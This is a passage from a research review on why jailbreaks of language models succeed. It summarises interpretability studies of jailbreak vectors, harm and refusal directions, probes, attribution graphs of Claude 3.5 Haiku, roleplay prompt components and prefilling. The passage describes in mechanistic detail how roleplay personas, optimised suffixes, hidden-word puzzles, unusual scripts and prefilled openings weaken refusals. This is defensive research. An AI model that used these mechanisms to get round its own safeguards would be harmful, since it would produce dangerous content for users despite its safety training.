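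The second view fits readable attacks such as stories, puzzles and persuasive arguments, which can change what a request appears to be. It also fits the finding that base models already represent harm, because a prompt that doesn't activate that representation would also avoid the refusal. But it cannot explain prefilling. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) points out that prefilling leaves the harm representation at the last prompt token unchanged.

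If this view is right, the harmfulness signal measured inside the model should fall more when a jailbreak succeeds than when it fails, and restoring that signal should bring back the refusal.

### One vector against many jailbreaks

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026; first posted in 2024) tested whether different jailbreaks change a model's activations in the same way. The researchers used 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, including roleplay, rules against refusing, requests split into pieces, and optimised suffixes. Most of the jailbreaks came from the collection that Wei and colleagues used in 2023. The main experiments covered four models that these attacks often defeat: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The researchers left out Base64 and a similar cipher, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks that disguise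 a request by encoding its text.

For each type of jailbreak $j$, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a request:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\big(a(\text{jailbreak}_j(q)) - a(q)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the activation in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction, and $D$ is a set of 282 requests. Averaging over these requests removes most of the topic-specific content and leaves the change the jailbreak adds.

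They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, none used to build that type's vector, and subtracted the vectors while the model ran. In Vicuna 13B, subtracting the vector from optimised suffixes stopped all 260 jailbreaks, including the 240 of other types. The least effective vector left 13% of them working, while a random vector of the same length left 66%. Conversely, adding a jailbreak vector to plain requests made Vicuna 13B give harmful answers 34% to 83% of the time, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random one.

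The attacks therefore share something that affects whether the model refuses. The random vector's result also shows that almost any disturbance would break about a third of these jailbreaks. The subtraction made Qwen refuse nearly every jailbreak, but it also lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

### How much of the shared effect is harmfulness

To find out what the attacks share, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector, the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful requests and on harmless versions of them. ChatGPT wrote the harmless versions, keeping as many of the original words as possible. For example, a question about hacking into someone's computer could become one about hacking into one's own creativity. Keeping the wording similar makes the vector less likely to reflect only the style of the harmful requests.

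The jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harmfulness vector in every main model except MPT 7B. The researchers then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction experiment with what remained. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over the vectors.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
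|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

Removing harmfulness reduced the vectors' advantage over a random vector by about 70% in the two Vicuna models, by about half in Qwen, and by almost nothing in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central shared mechanism in almost all their models, but not the only one.

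However, this test doesn't separate the second view from the first. Adding the harmfulness vector made the models refuse harmless questions, the same effect researchers use to identify a refusal direction. The vector may therefore contain both harmfulness and refusal signals, and subtracting a jailbreak vector that points away from it may simply push the model towards refusal.

Ball and colleagues also measured harmfulness directly, as the cosine similarity between the harmfulness vector and the activation at the end of the instruction. In most models, this similarity was lower under successful jailbreaks than for plain requests, but the size of the drop did not predict how well an attack worked. In Qwen, a roleplay attack that casts the model as an evil confidant succeeded about 96% of the time, although the similarity dropped only slightly. In MPT 7B, the drops were generally small, yet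 one attack succeeded on 99% of requests.

The largest drops came from two attacks that place the harmful request among innocent writing tasks, and one of them succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Both prompts end with an innocent task, so the activation at the end may partly reflect that task. The model could have represented the harmful request well a few dozen tokens earlier.

### Successful and failed attacks

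The averages in that study cover only successful jailbreaks. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared them with failures, using an early version of the same idea. They recorded last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of similar format and length, and reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most. They call the direction from the harmful centre $c_r$ to the harmless centre $c_a$ the acceptance direction:

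$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}.$$

In Llama 2 7B, plain harmful requests were on average 85.0 units from the harmless centre along this direction, compared with 72.6 for prompts with failed suffixes and 45.5 for those with successful suffixes. AutoDAN and PAIR showed the same order, although only 11 of 100 AutoDAN attempts and 6 of 100 PAIR attempts succeeded. *JailbreakLens* (2024) later tracked changes in harmfulness perception under seven attack strategies in five models, and found that they coincided with activation changes in key components.

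Lin and colleagues also tested whether movement along the acceptance direction helps cause jailbreaks to succeed. When they changed the suffix search to reward this movement, its success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26.2% to 62.3%. The same change did little for AutoDAN in most models and made it less successful on Gemma 7B. They attribute this to the large role of chance in AutoDAN's search.

However, movement towards the harmless centre was neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak to succeed. In Llama 2 7B, failed prompts from the changed search were only 32.6 units from the harmless centre, closer than the successful prompts from the ordinary search. In Vicuna 7B, suffixes moved prompts further from the harmless centre, from 14.5 units to 31.7, and still succeeded on 99 of 100 requests. Lin and colleagues suspect that each model represents harmfulness differently, which would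 explain why suffixes made for one model often failed on another.

### A hidden word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Averages over hundreds of prompts cannot show how a disguise works step by step. The clearest step-by-step example in a production model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), which uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs split the model's computation into features and estimate how much each feature contributes to others and to the next token.

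The first prompt was a plain request for bomb-making instructions. The word "bomb" activated features related to bombs and weapons. These combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, then features for dangerous and harmful requests, and finally refusal features, which made "I" more likely as the first word of the response.

In the jailbreak, the user hid the word in a puzzle that Claude had to solve as it answered. Claude wrote the word correctly, but the graph showed no feature that combined the letters into the meaning "bomb" before it did so. Instead, separate groups of features worked out the letters in parallel, and each contributed directly to the output. Claude also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, which makes sense if it was producing letters and not a word it had already represented.

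The model did not start refusing as soon as the word appeared. At that token, the researchers found two features plausibly related to harm or refusal, but these were only about 30% and 10% as active as they were for the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model represented the topic and the request for instructions but had not connected them. To test this, they strongly activated a bomb-making feature at that token. The harmful-request features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

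Claude then began its answer by restating the request in ordinary words. The features for making a bomb rose to roughly 80% of the level they reach when the request is made plainly, but the model continued with some general information. Its tendency to finish a sentence it had started was now competing with the harm signal. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests and features for new sentences together made "However" more likely, and the model refused to give details.

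The first part of this example is good evidence for the second view, because the harmful meaning was missing when the answer began and adding it could cause a refusal. The evidence calls for some caution because the researchers set the feature to ten times the level it later reached naturally. Attribution graphs also show little about why a feature stays inactive. The researchers warn that other jailbreaks may work differently, and this one only partly succeeded.

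Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an unexpected result for a closely related prompt. When the researchers wrote the same word as separate letters, Claude refused, but they found no clear role for the features for making a bomb. Claude also refused when they asked how to detect a bomb instead, although it answered that question when they used the original puzzle. The researchers speculate that separated letters resemble attacks the model learned to refuse in training, but the graph did not confirm this. It therefore matters whether a harm measurement responds to what a prompt asks for or to how it is written.

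### When the probe fails instead of the model

The main objection to the second view is that when a jailbreak scores low on a harm direction, the model may still represent the harm in a way the probe does not detect. Researchers usually find the direction using plain requests and then apply it to jailbreaks, which are often long, oddly formatted or unreadable.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same datasets as the training data, but it often collapsed on new datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, another standard collection.

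The probes seemed to rely on wording. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well on familiar data. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The Llama probe correctly classified only 20.6% of these harmless AdvBench requests, but 96.0% after the researchers paraphrased them. Wang and colleagues include the study by Lin and colleagues in the work they re-examine.

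Their accuracy figures probably overstate the problem. A probe can score harmful requests higher than harmless ones and still put both on the same side of its threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided this by measuring AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes reached an AUC of about 81% on HarmBench without training on it. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, so some of what the probes learned carried over.

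David and Fomin also found that the text around a request affects how well a probe works. Asking the model to classify the user's message raised the HarmBench figure to 91%. Across several datasets, the instruction helped about as much on average with the labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". A jailbreak also surrounds the request with instructions, which could make a probe less accurate.

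The measured harmfulness of a request also depends on which direction is used. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, found that the same harmful requests looked safe with a direction taken from response tokens but very unsafe with one taken from prompt tokens. Both directions showed a similar drop at the sentences where the model generated reasons to comply, and a change that appears in several measurements is more convincing than any single score.

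The objection applies less to Ball and colleagues than to many other probing studies, because their harmful and harmless requests shared most of their words. But those pairs were plain requests, so they do not show that the harmfulness vector works equally well inside a roleplay or next to an optimised suffix.

### Testing the two explanations

A better test puts a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one inside the same jailbreak. If $\bar{s}$ is the average harm score, researchers can compare the gap between the two kinds of request with and without the jailbreak text:

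$$G = \bar{s}(\text{harmful}) - \bar{s}(\text{harmless}).$$

Suppose plain harmful requests score 3 and harmless ones $-1$, a gap of 4. If they score 0 and $-4$ inside the jailbreak, both scores have fallen by 3, but the gap is still 4, so the model still separates the two kinds of request. If they instead score 0 and $-0.1$, the gap has almost disappeared, as the second view predicts.

Even then, the old probe may be measuring the wrong direction. To check, researchers can train a new probe on requests inside jailbreaks and test it on jailbreaks left out of its training. If the new probe separates harmful from harmless requests, the information was present and the old probe missed it. The second view becomes much more likely if no probe can separate them.

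Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a large dataset of matched requests inside 257 jailbreak templates and four encodings. Their results also show why one failed probe is weak evidence that a model no longer registers harm. Across 20 base models, probes improved with more training labels and with larger models. In their test of true and false statements, a probe on Qwen 2.5 0.5B needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, compared with 240 for the 72B model. Many jailbreak studies use only a few hundred examples.

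Researchers also need to check the harmless versions. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* uses matched pairs in four roleplay settings, but one of its supposedly harmless requests was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing those two pairs changed the results by less than one percentage point. For encoded requests, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) adds that researchers must measure whether a model can decode the harmless versions as well as the harmful ones. Otherwise, a difference in comprehension could be mistaken for a difference in how the model treats harm.

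*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) studies disguised requests without a harm probe, testing ten open models on requests written in unusual scripts, including Arabic in Latin letters. To test comprehension, Bin Safi showed a model four possible meanings and read the probability it gave to each answer letter, so it had no chance to refuse. Qwen3 4B identified the right meaning 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet it refused only 5% of the harmful requests in Latin letters, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

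The model could therefore work out the meaning when a task required it, but often did not seem to when answering normally. Asking models to decode the request before responding raised the refusal rate in 11 of 15 model-script combinations. This resembles the Claude case, where the harmful meaning became active only after the model had written it out. A delay within the network may have a similar effect. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) found that the internal meaning of a disguised word became harmful only in layers after the one used to measure refusal.

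In Bin Safi's experiment, however, most of the lost refusals did not become successful jailbreaks. The ten models went off topic in 64.2% of their answers to harmful requests in Latin-letter Arabic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses in the study contained specific harmful content. A model that misses the meaning of a request may not refuse it, but it often can't answer it either. A disguise produces harmful compliance only if the model recovers enough of the meaning to give a useful answer, but does so too late or too weakly to trigger a refusal.

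## Third view: the model registers the harm but does not act on it

Many jailbreaks don't disguise the harmful request. A roleplay prompt can state it in plain English, between a character description and a list of instructions. According to the third view, the model represents such a request as harmful but complies anyway, because the jailbreak keeps that information from producing a refusal.

In this account, recognising harm and refusing are separate computations. The model recognises that a request is harmful while processing its words, but whether it refuses depends on what it computes later, at the end-of-prompt tokens. The harm signal normally influences that later computation, but the connection may be fragile because safety training builds it from a limited set of examples. A persona or an odd string of characters could break the connection even though the model still recognises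 the harm.

Like the first view, this one predicts a drop along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. It conflicts with the disguise view, which predicts a weaker harm signal in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones. If jailbreaks only break the connection between the harm signal and refusal, the signal at the request should be about equally strong in both, and the difference should appear later in the prompt.

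### Harm that stays readable under attack

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, asked whether Vicuna 13B complies with jailbreaks because it represents the requests as harmless. They paired 64 harmful requests from AdvBench with 64 ordinary messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They computed the difference in the model's activations within each pair, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction correctly classified more than 90% of new requests as harmful or harmless.

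Zou and colleagues then tried two attacks, an instruction to begin with words of agreement and a single optimised suffix. Vicuna refused 99% of harmful requests with no attack, 65% with the instruction and 16% with the suffix, yet the direction still classified over 90% of requests correctly. They concluded that the model must have complied for some reason other than mistaking the requests for safe.

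A second experiment supports their conclusion. They edited the activations to strengthen the harm signal where it was already present and suppress it where it was not. With this edit, refusal under the suffix rose from 16% to 83%, while Vicuna still answered 92% of harmless requests, down from 98%. If the suffix had removed the harm signal from harmful requests, the edit should have made the model more likely to comply with them.

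The evidence comes from one weakly defended model and one suffix. AdvBench requests also differ from ShareGPT messages in style, so the direction may partly track style, a problem that Wang and colleagues later found in other probes. Accuracy shows only that the two groups stayed apart, so the harm signal could still have weakened in both.

This result is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix lowers activation along the refusal direction to the level of harmless requests, if the model has separate signals for harm and refusal. A suffix can then lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. The two findings would conflict if the refusal direction simply measured harm, because the suffix should then have made the harm hard to detect.

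### Two signals at two tokens

The main evidence for two signals comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. The model has already processed the whole request before it reaches those tokens, so they must contribute to the refusal. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

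Because harm and refusal usually go together, Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted, and harmless requests that it refused. All of them were plain requests with no jailbreak text. The researchers took the two ordinary groups as reference points and measured which one each exception was closer to. One version of their score for an activation $x$ is

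$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the centre of a group. A positive score means that $x$ looks more like a refused harmful request.

At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted tended to fall near those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused tended to fall near those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the prompt, accepted harmful requests instead fell near accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless requests fell near refused harmful ones. The activation at the end of the request thus seems to reflect what the user asked for, and the activation at the end of the prompt what the model is about to do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tested neighbouring tokens, and the last request token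 was the only one where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests grouped by harmfulness in every model.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters leave another explanation open. The end of the prompt might still encode harm, but the model might represent the exceptions incorrectly by that point. It would then accept a harmful request because it represented the request as harmless.

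Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. The two are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But ordinary steering can't show whether they represent different things, because adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests. The steering might have made the request seem harmful or triggered the refusal directly, and the output looks the same in both cases.

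### A test that reverses the meaning of "no"

Zhao and colleagues designed a task to distinguish a direction that represents harm from one that only promotes refusal. They put a request into a sentence about what the user wants, then ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Harm normally leads to negative words such as "I cannot", but here it leads to an agreeable one. The harm direction should therefore push the answer toward "Certainly", and the refusal direction should push it toward "No".

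Given a harmless request to make a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The reverse test used a request to make a bomb and subtracted the harmfulness direction.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
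| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No (added) |

The bottom right answer is the most informative. Adding more of the refusal direction to a request about a bomb switched the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this task means the request is harmless. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to have produced a negative word regardless of what the word meant in the task. These are single examples, but the same pattern held on the wider set of requests, though steering along the refusal direction only "generally" left the judgment of harm unchanged.

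However, the steering might have promoted negative words and have little to do with refusal, since answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. A reader who raised a related question in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* was told that outputs become mixed once the prompt no longer prescribes the two answers. Sometimes the model ignores the question and declines, and sometimes it still says something like "No". The direction probably promotes several kinds of negative replies, with a full refusal being the usual one in a chat.

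That reading fits the odd refusals about yoga in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, but it does not explain why their refusal direction was already active in base models. The direction may well represent a mix of harm and refusal.

Two further findings suggest that models learn the two signals separately. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, such as kinds of crime or abuse, while refusal directions are more consistent. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing but the harm signal stayed largely unchanged. Since training can evidently remove refusal and leave the harm signal in place, it is more plausible that a prompt can do the same for one conversation.

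*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* (2026), an exploratory study of a model family with public training checkpoints, also supports this view. A harmfulness direction taken from a late stage of pretraining already steers the finished chat model modestly, and directions from any stage after pretraining steer it much more effectively. It seems that the model first learns to recognize harm, and that later training gives this recognition more influence over what the model does.

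### What happens to the two signals in a jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues applied the same scores to jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal score was negative overall, meaning that activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests the model accepts. The harm score stayed high for some jailbreaks but not all, and they claim only that "certain" methods work by lowering refusal alone. *HARC* gives one clear case in Llama 3.1 8B, where a persona attack lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal intact in the late layers, where the two directions differ most.

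If a jailbroken model still represents the harm, its activations could be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation at the last request token falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text, on prompts that had successfully jailbroken the models. Latent Guard was competitive overall and did especially well on persuasion prompts. For Qwen2, it caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard caught 17.8%.

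Qwen2 had answered every request in this test, yet its activations grouped 75% of them with harmful requests. Persuasion is a plausible way to disguise harm, but a disguise could explain only the remaining quarter. We learn less about jailbreaks from Llama Guard's low figure, because it reflects how a different model, with its own training and threshold, classifies the same text.

The researchers also tested Latent Guard on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and it was particularly good at recognising these as harmless. Its success on persuasion jailbreaks is therefore unlikely to come from a general bias towards labelling requests harmful. But the experiment only involved reading the activations, so it doesn't explain why the harm signal had so little effect on later layers.

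### Following the signal through a roleplay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li looked for the point where the connection weakens. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. For each, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then put both versions into four roleplay prompts, which present the request as part of an academic analysis of threats, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study.

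The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and the collection. When the requests were inside the roleplay, they refused at most 10.4% on average across the four prompts.

The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of the request and, separately, over the end-of-prompt tokens. At each place they subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. Call this difference $r$ for plain requests and $\delta$ for requests inside the roleplay. They measured how much of the original difference survives with a projection score,

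$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the model separates the two kinds of request as strongly as before and along the same direction. A score near 0 means that little separation remains along that direction.

Suppose $r = (4, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$. The dot product is $0.5 \times 4 + 1 \times 0 = 2$ and the squared length of $r$ is 16, so the score is $2/16 = 0.125$. The difference has shrunk from length 4 to about 1.12, or 28% of the original, and has turned, so its cosine similarity with $r$ is only 0.45. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.45 gives the same score, up to rounding. The researchers measured similar values at the end-of-prompt tokens of Llama 3.1 on AdvBench, where the length fell to 29% and the cosine similarity was 0.47. At the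 request, the length stayed at 99% and the cosine similarity was 0.81.

The table shows the scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. It includes only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and separates those it stopped refusing under the roleplay from those it still refused.

| Model | Request, refusal removed | Request, refusal survived | End of prompt, refusal removed | End of prompt, refusal survived |
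|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

In the three models with both kinds of case, when roleplay succeeded, scores were 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the end of the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation because they suppose that a relay carries information about harm from the request to the refusal. Scores on HarmBench were similar, at 0.79 to 0.85 at the request and 0.17 to 0.25 at the end.

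A high score at the request is only limited evidence that the model still registers the harm. Harmful requests use different words from their harmless counterparts, and the roleplay leaves those words in place. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes each pair's topic but not the vocabulary that harmful requests share, so part of the difference would remain even if the model had stopped treating the requests as harmful. Instructions after the request also can't affect the score there, because attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones. The researchers note this effect of order, and they do not claim to have confirmed that the difference represents harm.

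A low score at the end of the prompt is also partly to be expected. If the model is about to answer both the harmful request and the harmless one, activations that reflect its upcoming behaviour will differ little between them.

Comparing failed and successful roleplay avoids some of these problems, because the vocabulary issue affects both groups. At the request, the score was about the same in both groups, and in Gemma it was higher when the roleplay succeeded. If the roleplay worked by disguising the harm, the score should have been lower when it succeeded. The groups differed at the end of the prompt, where the score was two to three times as high when the model still refused.

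Some groups were very small. Under one roleplay prompt, Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests. The researchers repeated the comparison with a shared reference direction and left out prompts with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals. The gap at the end of the prompt remained in every version. The plain requests to Llama and Qwen also came with a short system prompt that the roleplay versions lacked, which complicates the comparison. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.

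The pattern also holds in another model and with other prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, the security exercise raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%, and successful cases scored 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the end of the prompt. In the three smaller models tested, automatically generated roleplay prompts scored 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 at the end. These scores are averages over all layers, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

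### Repairing the end of the prompt

If the lost difference at the end of the prompt causes the compliance, putting it back should restore the refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, $r - \delta$, to the end-of-prompt activations of harmful roleplay prompts, one layer at a time. In the example above, the missing part is $(3.5, -1)$. At the best layer and strength, Llama refused 100% of the AdvBench requests in all four roleplays. When they instead removed the component along $r$ from plain harmful requests, up to 96.8% no longer got a refusal.

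The repair results are exploratory. The researchers computed the direction from the same requests they tested it on, then picked the strongest effects from many layers and strengths. The best repairs also added 1.5 to 3 times the missing amount, so they did more than restore it. As with the refusal direction, a large enough push towards refusal may work regardless of what the roleplay changed. The effect also varied widely. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise and by 0.2 for the military briefing.

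### Taking a roleplay apart

The later experiments used separate requests for choosing an edit and for testing it. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested which parts of a roleplay prompt make the jailbreak work. They divided each prompt into a persona, which gives the model an identity and an assignment, a scenario, which places the request in a situation, and a suffix, which lists tasks, rules and output instructions in readable text, unlike the optimised strings in other attacks. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 requests. The table shows averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

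| Parts present | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The three parts raised harmful compliance by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points separately, and by 66 together. This may be because refusal works roughly like a threshold, where each part weakens the signal a little and the model changes its answer only once the total loss is large enough. The table can't confirm this because it contains only answers. The judge's labels were also uncertain for roughly one answer in six across the four models. The gains from adding a scenario to a suffix, or a suffix to a scenario, stay positive even if every uncertain label is counted against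 them, but the finer comparisons may not hold.

A broken link between harm and refusal explains why the model doesn't decline, but the content of its answer depends on other parts of the prompt. The model refused about as often when the scenario was combined with the persona as when it was combined with the suffix, but harmful compliance was 15 points lower with the persona. The suffix states what the answer should contain, which probably turns some vague or evasive answers into harmful ones.

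The researchers then checked whether the parts of a prompt affect compliance through the end-of-prompt tokens. They kept the full text of a prompt with a scenario and a suffix, and shifted its end-of-prompt activations towards the average for prompts without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell in all four models, by 13.2 to 71.7 percentage points. The same edit for the suffix lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. When the prompt also had a persona, the effects were less consistent, and several in the Qwen models were close to zero.

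Some of these edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. The scenario edit raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that only repaired the connection between harm and refusal should not have affected most of these requests. In Gemma, at least, the edit seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

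### Heads and MLPs in Llama

Chowdhury and colleagues patched individual components in Llama 3.1 8B, using AdvBench requests and the security exercise without its persona. They ran the full prompt but replaced a component's output at the end-of-prompt tokens with its output there when one part of the roleplay was missing.

Three attention heads in layer 15 accounted for much of the scenario's effect. Replacing their outputs reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points on 258 test requests (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. For the suffix, the most influential component was the MLP in layer 10. Replacing its output reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5 points. Replacing random groups of other heads did not have these effects. However, most of the test requests had appeared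 in the researchers' earlier analyses, so the test was not fully independent.

Unlike the broader edits, these replacements hardly changed refusal on harmless requests. For the scenario heads, refusal rose by 0.4 points. But the experiment can't show that the replacement preserves good answers, because the unedited model already answered the harmless versions of this prompt poorly. Only 14.3% of its answers were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

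Patching in the other direction had weaker effects. When the researchers copied the scenario heads' outputs from the full prompt into a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points. For the suffix heads, the rise was 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The heads therefore matter to a jailbreak that is already in place, but they do little to create one without the other changes the text causes.

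It is also unclear what the heads compute. The researchers suspected that the scenario heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Llama refused all the sampled requests when told to carry out the activity, but often gave harmful answers when told to analyse it. Moving the heads' outputs from the "carry out" prompts into the "analyse" prompts cut harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, which is consistent with this idea. But moving them between two differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed harmful compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads are evidently sensitive to wording too, so the suspected distinction explains only part of their behaviour.

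Finally, the researchers tested their guess that the MLP in layer 10 acts through the three heads in layer 12. On a set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP's output lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 points. If this effect passed through the heads, holding them at their original outputs should have weakened it, but the drop stayed at 40.6 points. Holding a random group of heads fixed weakened it slightly. Similar tests on other layers found no pathway either, and none of the replacements showed that these components affect refusal by changing the difference between harmful and harmless requests, after which the relay is named.

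## Fourth view: a competing pull outweighs refusal

According to the fourth view, a jailbreak strengthens a competing tendency until it outweighs refusal, so a model could fail to refuse even if its refusal signal is as strong as usual. To refuse, the model has to produce particular words, and other tendencies it has learned also affect which words come next. These include continuing a text consistently, obeying instructions about format and staying in character.

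This view applies Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives to the model's internals. On this view, safety training is a small correction to a model trained mostly to continue text. The view is most convincing for prefilling, which works even though it can't change the refusal signal at the end-of-prompt tokens.

If this view is right, the refusal signal should stay near its usual strength during a jailbreak, and weakening the competing tendency should restore refusal without any direct change to the signal.

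### Safety training on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the base version's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate in the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining seldom goes on to help, so safety training can achieve a lot by teaching only the opening.

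Qi and colleagues also gave the chat and base models harmful answers that another model had written, and compared the models' next-token probabilities at each position. The chat models' probabilities differed greatly from the base models' over the first few tokens, but were much closer to them for the rest of the answer.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ can be split into the probability of its first token and the probability of the rest:

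$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The chance of the harmful answer drops from 40% to 0.08%, and the model looks safe. But an attacker who prefills the first token in effect sets the first factor to 1, which raises the chance to 80%.

Training is unlikely to change the second factor much. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start to help with a crime and then stop. If training instead uses ratings of the model's own answers, a model that already opens with refusals hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises what would follow one.

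Llama 2 7B complied with harmful requests 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% of the time when 40 were. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

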